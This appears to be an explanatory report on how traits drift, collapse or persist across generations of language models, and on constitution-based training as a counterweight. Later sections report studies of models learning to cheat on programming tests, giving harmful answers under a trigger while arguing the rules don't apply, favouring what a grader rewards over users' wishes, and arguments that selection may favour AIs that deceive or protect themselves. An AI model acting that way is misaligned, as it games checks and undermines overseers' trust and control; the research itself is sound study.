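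*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) reports a chain of 50 retellings of a story. The story stayed unchanged for long periods between bursts of change, and from generation 14 to 41 it kept within a narrow range of meanings. The word "magic" survived almost throughout, while "learn" soon disappeared. Perez and colleagues suggest that the story may have reached an attractor. One chain can't establish this, because chains with different starting stories would also have to end up in the same range of meanings.

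Perez and colleagues also ran groups of ten model copies that exchanged stories. The stories became more alike over ten generations, and did so fastest when every copy saw all the others' stories. When half the copies in a group were told to be creative, the stories changed much as they did when every copy was. The instructions had a large effect, so the chains reflect the combined bias of a model and its prompt. Perez and colleagues call these results preliminary.

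### Retraining in every generation

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a new model in each generation. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone, and had each model write the training data for the next. In most experiments, every generation started from the same original model, so the trait could pass on only through the text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trait from 1 to 100 using answers to 12 questions.

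Traits usually faded or held steady. When each generation learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, the mystical tone stayed about the same, as we would expect if more examples slow the drift towards the base model. In other runs, the tone lasted at least 20 generations without growing.

Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's. This happened in only 12 of 270 runs in which models learned from documents. Some of the 12 may be due to luck, because a run with several late generations had several chances to pass the threshold.

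Amplification was also fragile when models learned from answers to users' questions. Superstitious optimism grew in a chain that began with 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth generation in one that began with 26. None of ten repeats of a chain in which it had grown, using the same first model but new random seeds, reproduced the growth. Where traits did grow, the writing usually got much worse, and one model's answers became little more than rows of lucky emojis.

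Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained each generation to prefer the previous model's answers over the original model's. When training continued from the previous model's weights, traits grew in many settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model in each generation mostly prevented this growth.

The two versions differ in transmission. A restart gives every student the same prior, which limits how far one round of training can move the student. Without restarts, each round begins where the last one ended and moves the model further in the same direction, so the convergence proof no longer applies. Companies that keep updating one model on users' preferences are closer to the second version, although the trait would keep growing only if users kept preferring more of it.

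Roe and colleagues also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that iterated training amplifies biases already in a model's prior. This is consistent with Roe and colleagues' results, because they implanted the traits they studied. In a chain of restarts, a trait that the base model is biased against should fade, while one that it is already biased towards could grow.

### Ten generations of owls

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, follows a hidden trait through ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl in answer to various questions. Each copy then continued 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained words, and a fresh copy of Qwen trained on the rest. Later generations repeated the process, so only the first teachers trained on text about owls.

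The researchers asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

| Generation | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|
| First teachers | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 21.1% |

More than half of the total loss occurred in the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the models kept an average of 86% of the previous generation's rate up to generation five, and 93% from then on. If they had kept 86% throughout, only about 14% of the answers would have mentioned owls by generation ten. The slowing could mean that the trait levels off above zero, but ten generations are too few to distinguish this from a very slow decline to zero.

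The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed it, the generation-ten students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers. The first teachers still mentioned owls in 80% of theirs, so the questions could detect the trait without the prompt.

However, an internal measure stayed positive for every question. It measures how far a student's internal activity has shifted from the original model's in the direction that the other lineages' teachers shifted. Without the system prompt, the measure was about 30% as large as with it. Some unrelated directions also gave positive values, so a positive value doesn't prove that the shift concerns owls. Adding a student's average shift to the original model's activity gave better evidence. Without a system prompt,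 the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, although the students themselves never had. Shifts from a control lineage with no owl-loving ancestor did not have this effect.

A developer who tested only without the system prompt would therefore conclude that the trait was gone, even though it could return in another setting. The Price equation has the same weakness, because it tracks only the behaviour the researchers measured, in the conditions where they measured it.

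The study covers one harmless trait in one model, and every student started from the same weights as its teacher. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three lineages because a high share of the teacher's replies passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, although all eight named owls every time. In another lineage, the teacher wrote mostly words, which left few lists for training, and the preference didn't reach the students. The average lineage may therefore lose the trait sooner than these three did.

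### Losing variety without changing the mean

All these experiments track the average level of a trait. Model collapse can happen while that average stays the same, because it is a loss of variety.

Chance alone can cause it. Suppose a share p of a model's answers open with a joke, and the next model learns from N of those answers, chosen at random. If it reproduces them exactly, its own share p′ will on average equal p, but will vary around it with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The variance among a model's answers is p(1 − p), and its expected value in the next generation is

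E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N).

Each generation therefore loses 1/N of the remaining variance on average. With 20 answers per generation, about 60% of the original variance (0.95¹⁰) is left after ten generations.

| Answers per generation (N) | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

If many such lineages all start with models that open half of their answers with a joke, about half of the lineages will eventually always open with a joke and the other half never will. The average across lineages will still be about 50%, but no model will vary from one answer to the next in whether it opens with a joke.

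Rare behaviour disappears first. An opening that appears in 1% of answers has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 20. If it is absent, a student that only reproduces its data can't recover it, but one that starts from a varied base model might.

Companies train on millions of examples, but a set of a million answers may include only 20 about an obscure subject, and N is then 20 for that subject. Many learners also favour common variants. Like the curated loops described earlier, this bias removes variety faster than chance does. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) describes an experiment by Hudson Kam and Newport in which adults learned an invented language. Each noun appeared with its usual determiner (a word like "the") 60% of the time. When 16 other determiners shared the remaining 40%, the learners used the usual one nearly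 90% of the time.

Even a weak tendency of this kind accumulates over generations. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two studies in which chains of adults gradually eliminated all unpredictable variation from an invented language, although each person was only weakly biased against such variation.

### A Price equation for categories

Variance suits numerical traits, but many traits are categories, such as which language a model replies in or which animal it names. Numbering the categories doesn't help, because the direction of change then depends on the numbering. In an example from Mann, a shop has equal numbers of red, green and blue balls, and a child takes only the red ones. If red is 0, green 1 and blue 2, the average falls from 1 in the shop to 0 among the child's balls, but if the numbers are reversed, it rises from 1 to 2.

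Mann's solution is to represent each colour by a list with a single 1 in it: (1, 0, 0) for red, (0, 1, 0) for green and (0, 0, 1) for blue. The average of these lists is the distribution of colours, at first (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The Price equation then works exactly as before:

change in distribution = (Σ p′z − Σ pz) + (Σ p′z′ − Σ p′z),

where z and z′ are now lists. The child's choice gives a selection term of (+2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If half of the red balls then turn green, the transmission term is (−1/2, +1/2, 0). The total is (+1/6, +1/6, −1/3), so the child ends up with equal numbers of red and green balls and no blue ones.

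We could get the same figures by applying the ordinary equation three times, once for each colour. The advantage of Mann's version is that it keeps the whole distribution in view, so a missing category is obvious. A single number for variety is still useful, and Ferdinand and colleagues use entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

In Mann's example it falls from 1.58 bits to 1, a loss of 37%.

Random collapse doesn't show up in either version of the equation when the results are averaged over many lineages. Random copying is as likely to raise a category's share as to lower it, so the expected change is zero for every category. To detect the collapse, researchers have to calculate the entropy of each lineage separately and then average those values.

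### Keeping real data

Mann also considers categories that start with a share of zero and appear later, as when animals migrate into a population. Real data can similarly bring back variants that the previous model in a lineage had lost. Roe and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Dohmatob and colleagues, which found that mixing real data with synthetic data can prevent collapse.

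The random-copying model shows why a small amount can be enough. Suppose each training example has a probability r of being a fresh piece of human writing, and otherwise comes from the previous model. In the long run, the share of the original variance that remains is

1 − (1/N) / (1 − (1 − r)²(1 − 1/N)).

With 20 examples per generation and r = 0.1, variance levels off at about 78% of its original value. Without real data, it would fall to zero.

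Developers can also keep the original human examples and add each model's output to a growing pool. If the pool starts with 20 human examples, and each generation learns from the whole pool and adds 20 more, the pool always keeps about 97% of its original variance on average. The losses shrink because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool. The 97% figure is this report's own calculation and assumes unbiased copying. If every model overproduces common answers, the pool will become less varied as it grows, and the original examples will make up an ever smaller share of it.

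Real data might also limit the growth of unwanted traits. Roe and colleagues suggest alternating preference training with ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed, carefully chosen data set, so that a model that never restarts still returns regularly to the same examples. They haven't tested this.

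## Constitution-guided training data as a counterweight to selection

Every generation in a lineage of models can train on the same examples of good behaviour. A model can generate these examples from a constitution, a written statement of the values a model should have, so people don't have to write them. The constitution can stay the same while teachers and students change, so training on it keeps pulling each generation in the same direction.

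### Critique, revision and ranking

Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It starts with a model that human feedback has already made helpful, and aims to make it harmless too, without asking people to label harmful answers. The steps are:

1. Send the model prompts designed to draw harmful answers, and collect what it writes.
2. Pick a principle from the constitution and ask the model to criticize its own answer in the light of it.
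3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer to meet the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated with other principles.
4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions.
5. Have the fine-tuned model write two answers to each prompt, and ask a model which of the two fits a principle better.
6. Train a scoring model on these choices, along with people's choices about helpfulness, and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

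Asking for a critique first made the revisions more harmless than asking for a revision straight away. Crowdworkers judged the final models at least as good as models trained for harmlessness with human feedback.

Revision belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation whether the units are answers or models. If the units are answers, each original has one final revision, so all have the same cultural fitness and the selection term is zero. If the units are models, the transmission term includes the difference between the student and the teacher whose answers it learned from. Revision is therefore a designed transmission bias, like that of the cook who adds salt to every copied soup, except that the preference comes from a document.

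Ranking, by contrast, is selection among answers. Soubki and colleagues derive a version of the Price equation for reinforcement learning in which an answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero because an answer's harmfulness doesn't depend on which version of the model writes it. The effect of ranking would fall under transmission only if the analyst treated models, rather than answers, as the units of the population.

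The difference between ranking answers and revising them matters when a model consistently answers the same prompts harmfully. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. If a judge always picks the less harmful of two answers, only 16% of the chosen answers are harmful, because that is the chance that both answers in a pair are harmful. If the model instead always answers 40% of prompts harmfully and the rest harmlessly, both answers in a pair are alike, and the harmful share stays at 40%. Revision that repairs three quarters of the harmful answers would reduce the share to 10% in either case.

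Reflection, an AI company, had the same problem with a harmless habit, admitting to not knowing an answer. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that an early version of its Beam model did this so rarely that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. Reflection first fine-tuned the model on examples, about two thirds of which were admissions and one third correct answers. During reinforcement learning, it then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an admission and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the model was more likely than not to be right. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers when reasoning at length to 41% of the test questions that it declined when reasoning briefly. After reinforcement learning, the share was 12%.

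### Constitutions in current training

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known documents of this kind. Reflection's principles for Beam have three tiers. The first covers safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant, and no instruction may override it. The second covers accuracy and following instructions, and the third sets defaults for style and helpfulness that users can change. Reflection trained one teacher on these principles and another on tasks such as programming, then merged the two into Beam by on-policy distillation. Dedicated safety examples made up 1.6% of the first teacher's fine-tuning set, and about 58% of the set was shared with the other teacher.

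Developers have also extended the method to other stages of training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Model Spec Midtraining (2026) trains a model on documents about its values before it sees example conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a similar technique to instil beliefs about values, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) moves the training to the start of pretraining.

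Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, combined three of these ideas. They wrote a constitution with five rules for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two rules serve as tracers because the original model had neither preference. The researchers first trained the model on documents, written by Claude Opus 4.6, that described the rules in various settings. Next, the original model answered questions with the constitution in its context, and the researchers trained their model to give the same answers without it. Finally, they gave their model 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model judged whether its answers followed the constitution.

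The models then almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. Training was less effective for other rules. The models lied less than the original after the first two stages, but about as much after the third. Two of the three versions of the constitution produced models that took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original in a simulated workplace. A model's behaviour can therefore differ from what its constitution prescribes.

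A developer can also replace the values that another developer trained into a model. *Thomson* (2026) describes doing this to open models with a document called the Public AI Constitution. Models of both sizes moved a long way towards the constitution with essentially no loss of capability, though a measure of refusals worsened by 0.8%. The ease of the change is reassuring only if later developers also favour the constitution, since they could replace its values in the same way.

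### A balance between training and selection

Suppose users prefer models that don't correct them. Let z be candour, the share of a user's mistakes that a model points out, averaged over the teachers of one generation with each teacher counted by its number of students. Constitution training takes the students a fraction m of the way from z to a target z*. Developers then choose the next teachers from among those students, which shifts the average by S. The next generation of teachers averages

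z′ = z + m(z* − z) + S.

The average stops changing when the pull of training, m(z* − z), exactly offsets S. Solving for z gives

z = z* + S/m.

With S = −0.06, m = 0.3 and z* = 0.95, candour settles at 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Selection removes 0.06 per generation and training recovers 30% of the shortfall from z*, so the two balance when the shortfall reaches 0.20. If the first teachers average 0.95, the next three generations average 0.89, 0.85 and 0.82, and the remaining distance to 0.75 shrinks by 30% each time.

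The 0.75 figure applies to the models that other developers copy. Newly trained models average 0.81 before anyone has chosen among them. A laboratory that tests its new releases and an auditor who tests popular teachers would therefore get different figures from the same steady state.

The pull has the same form as the drift towards a base model's expectations in chains of Bayesian learners, but a constitution replaces those expectations with a chosen target. If the developer stops using the constitution, m is zero and candour falls by 0.06 per generation until it reaches the lower limit of the scale.

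Treating S as constant is the least realistic assumption. S is proportional to the trait's variance, and training every student towards one target reduces that variance. With m = 0.3, differences between teachers shrink to 70% and their variance to 49%. Unless new differences appear in each generation, selection fades and candour approaches 0.95 after all. If new differences do appear, at a constant rate, a stronger pull helps twice. Doubling m to 0.6 would raise the balance from 0.75 to 0.85 with S unchanged, but once we allow for the lower variance, S weakens to about −0.036 and the balance is about 0.89. (This calculation ignores the small amount of variance that selection itself removes.)

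The formula also assumes that m is the same at every level of the trait and in every situation. It can give values outside the scale, such as a candour of −0.25 when m = 0.05. And it assumes that S and m are independent, but a developer who trains harder for candour may produce a model that lectures its users, which would make S more negative.

### Wild animals or livestock?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour AI systems with undesirable traits. Systems vary, later ones inherit from earlier ones, and companies and armies keep those that help them win. A system that deceives people or protects its own position may outcompete one that doesn't. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk that doesn't require any system to be malicious. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people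 partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, competition rewards institutions that rely on people less, and people lose the means to correct them.

In the formula, such competition makes S more negative. At S = −0.15, with the same training as before, candour would settle at 0.45.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development resembles animal breeding more than evolution in the wild. Farmers bred for docility and got docile animals, even though farmers compete with one another. Developers can likewise choose models that obey and don't harm people, so competition between developers needn't produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be real if AI systems reproduced without human supervision.

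This reply answers well the claim that selection as such breeds selfishness, since the sign of S depends on what the people choosing want. It does less to show that S will favour the values in a constitution. People bred pugs for flat faces, which left the dogs struggling to breathe. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's remark that a breeder who selects one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts unintentionally, and trait hitchhiking can change models in the same way.

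The dispute depends partly on whether models with better values are worse at what customers pay for, which can be measured. In the Thomson work the loss in performance was close to zero, and in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment the scores for science knowledge and following instructions ended close to the original model's. The loss is easier to see in Beam, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones, giving customers whose harmless requests fail a reason to switch to another model.

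### Selection among training recipes

A deeper objection to relying on m is that the strength of the pull depends on the training recipe (the data, methods and settings that produce a model), and developers copy recipes from each other. For example, Khursheed and colleagues adapted their document-writing pipeline from the one for Model Spec Midtraining. If recipes with a weak pull do better commercially, they will spread and the counterweight will weaken.

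El Mouden and colleagues make the corresponding argument about people. The cultural traits that spread best by learning don't always help people have children. Where the two conflict, genetic selection favours minds that resist cultural traits that reduce reproduction. Over a long enough period, genetic selection therefore shapes the biases in the transmission term. In the AI version, recipes correspond to genes, and the values that models pass on correspond to culture.

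*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a formal model of such selection. Each recipe has a heritable trait between 0 and 1, the strength with which post-training imposes new conditions on the model. New recipes copy old ones with a probability that depends on fitness. We can treat m in the same way. If f is a recipe's fitness, selection changes the average m by

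cov(f, m) / E(f).

Suppose two equally common recipes have m = 0.4 and m = 0.2, and the weaker one attracts 1.5 times as many imitators. The average m falls from 0.30 to 0.28 in one round. If this continues until only the weaker recipe is left, and even weaker ones then appear, candour falls faster and faster. The figures below, calculated for this report, keep S at −0.06 and the target at 0.95.

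| Strength of training (m) | Candour settles at |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 |

A single number is a crude description of a recipe, and *Task Ecologies* acknowledges that its result depends on this simplification. Developers often copy several parts of a recipe together. A laboratory that adopts a rival's reinforcement learning may also adopt its safety data, in which case m could rise through selection for capability.

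The analogy with genes is also imperfect because a developer, unlike a gene, can foresee that a shortcut will weaken a model's values and decline to take it. As in Hendrycks's argument, whether one developer's restraint is enough depends on what happens to its market share. But laws can bar models whose training isn't trusted, and large customers can refuse to buy them, which changes a recipe's fitness directly. There seems to be no published estimate of cov(f, m) for real recipes, so even its sign is uncertain.

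### What later training does to trained values

Many developers train a model's values once and then train it for other purposes. Khursheed and colleagues tested the worst case, in which the later training rewards breaking the rules.

In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests had a certain stylistic trigger. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests with the trigger, up from 8%. The constitution-trained models were at 60% by then and caught up by step 120. When a reward for following the constitution replaced the ordinary reward on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%. The rate may have reached a balance or may just have been rising more slowly, and 120 steps are too few to tell. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm delayed the change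 about as much, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

The models still retained their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. This is worrying for anyone who measures a model's values by asking it to state them. It may also be useful, because a monitor could check the reasoning for such arguments.

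In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on programming tasks where they could score well by cheating. They then tested the models on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. Giving about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution didn't help, even though some of those questions were about gaming a metric. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the training tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original.

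The same model can have a strong pull m in conversation and a pull close to zero in programming. A developer who estimated m from conversations would expect a balance that the model never reaches on programming tasks.

Khursheed and colleagues deliberately made the opposition severe. Half of the prompts in the first experiment carried the trigger, and every programming task allowed cheating. They also studied only one model, of modest size. Results are more encouraging when later training has a different aim rather than an opposing one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much of the safety gain over helpfulness training alone remained after a further round of helpfulness training. Most of the gain remained in every model tested.

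Training for good traits can limit the harm from later training on bad examples. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), one model first received reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits, while a comparison model did not. Both then learned to give bad health advice. The table shows how far their scores fell on three broader tests.

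| Test | Without beneficial-trait training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models got worse at health questions, so the earlier training mainly stopped the damage from spreading. OpenAI calls the evidence preliminary. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main benefits on gpt-oss-20b, including resistance to prompts that assign the model a hostile persona, but got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

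Khursheed and colleagues cite conflicting results from other groups. In one study, the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later capability training. In another, a small amount of conflicting data erased what a model had learned from documents about its values. How well a value survives later training may depend on the stage at which the model learns it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning but leaves behaviour learned in pretraining much more intact.

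Repeating the original lessons is the most direct remedy. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulated small learners that first learned to follow a rule of good conduct and then moved to an environment that favoured breaking it to get a task done. At the highest learning rate, the probability of a violation rose from below 0.007 to 0.999 after 500 rounds. Networks that kept rehearsing all their past experience stayed at or below 0.0001. But rehearsal also preserves bad lessons. When the harmful environment came first, networks with full rehearsal still violated the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of better experience. These learners are far simpler than language models, so the results are weak evidence of how much rehearsal a real model needs.

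Distillation also weakens values unless they are renewed. If a constitution-trained teacher had a candour of 0.95 and its students' base model drew them towards 0.5, a resemblance slope of 0.74, the average for Tang and Yen's Qwen2.5-7B students, would put the first student at 0.83 and the third successive student at 0.68, even without selection.

### Forecasting what reinforcement learning will favour

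A developer can protect a value by strengthening m or by weakening the selection against it. The second approach requires knowing which traits the reward favours, and Reflection found a way to estimate this before training. Let π be the share of answers that show a behaviour, and g the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations. The log odds of the behaviour, L = log(π/(1 − π)), then change at the rate

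dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training set-up. The factor π(1 − π) is the variance of a yes-or-no trait, so a behaviour in half of all answers responds about 13 times as fast as one in 2% of them. If g is zero, the behaviour stays where fine-tuning left it.

Reflection fitted the constant on one run and applied a related equation, for the reward itself, to 318 runs. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains in reward, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best of several attempts. The equation for behaviours also correctly predicted whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards. Reflection used these predictions to choose filters and change rewards, which reduced templated answers and unnecessary formatting.

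This could help explain why values often survive training that neither rewards nor penalizes them, since g is then near zero. It can't be the whole explanation, because in Khursheed and colleagues' models the preference for America often eroded even when the later reward didn't penalize it, while the preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader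 will reward. Practice in any environment strengthens these strategies, so they gain more than a trick that works in only one.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. Developers vary training tasks to make models more capable, so they could also be promoting reward-seeking, even though many constitutions forbid gaming an evaluation.

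The evidence from real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI trained successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model to believe that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often chose what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been less varied or shorter, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.
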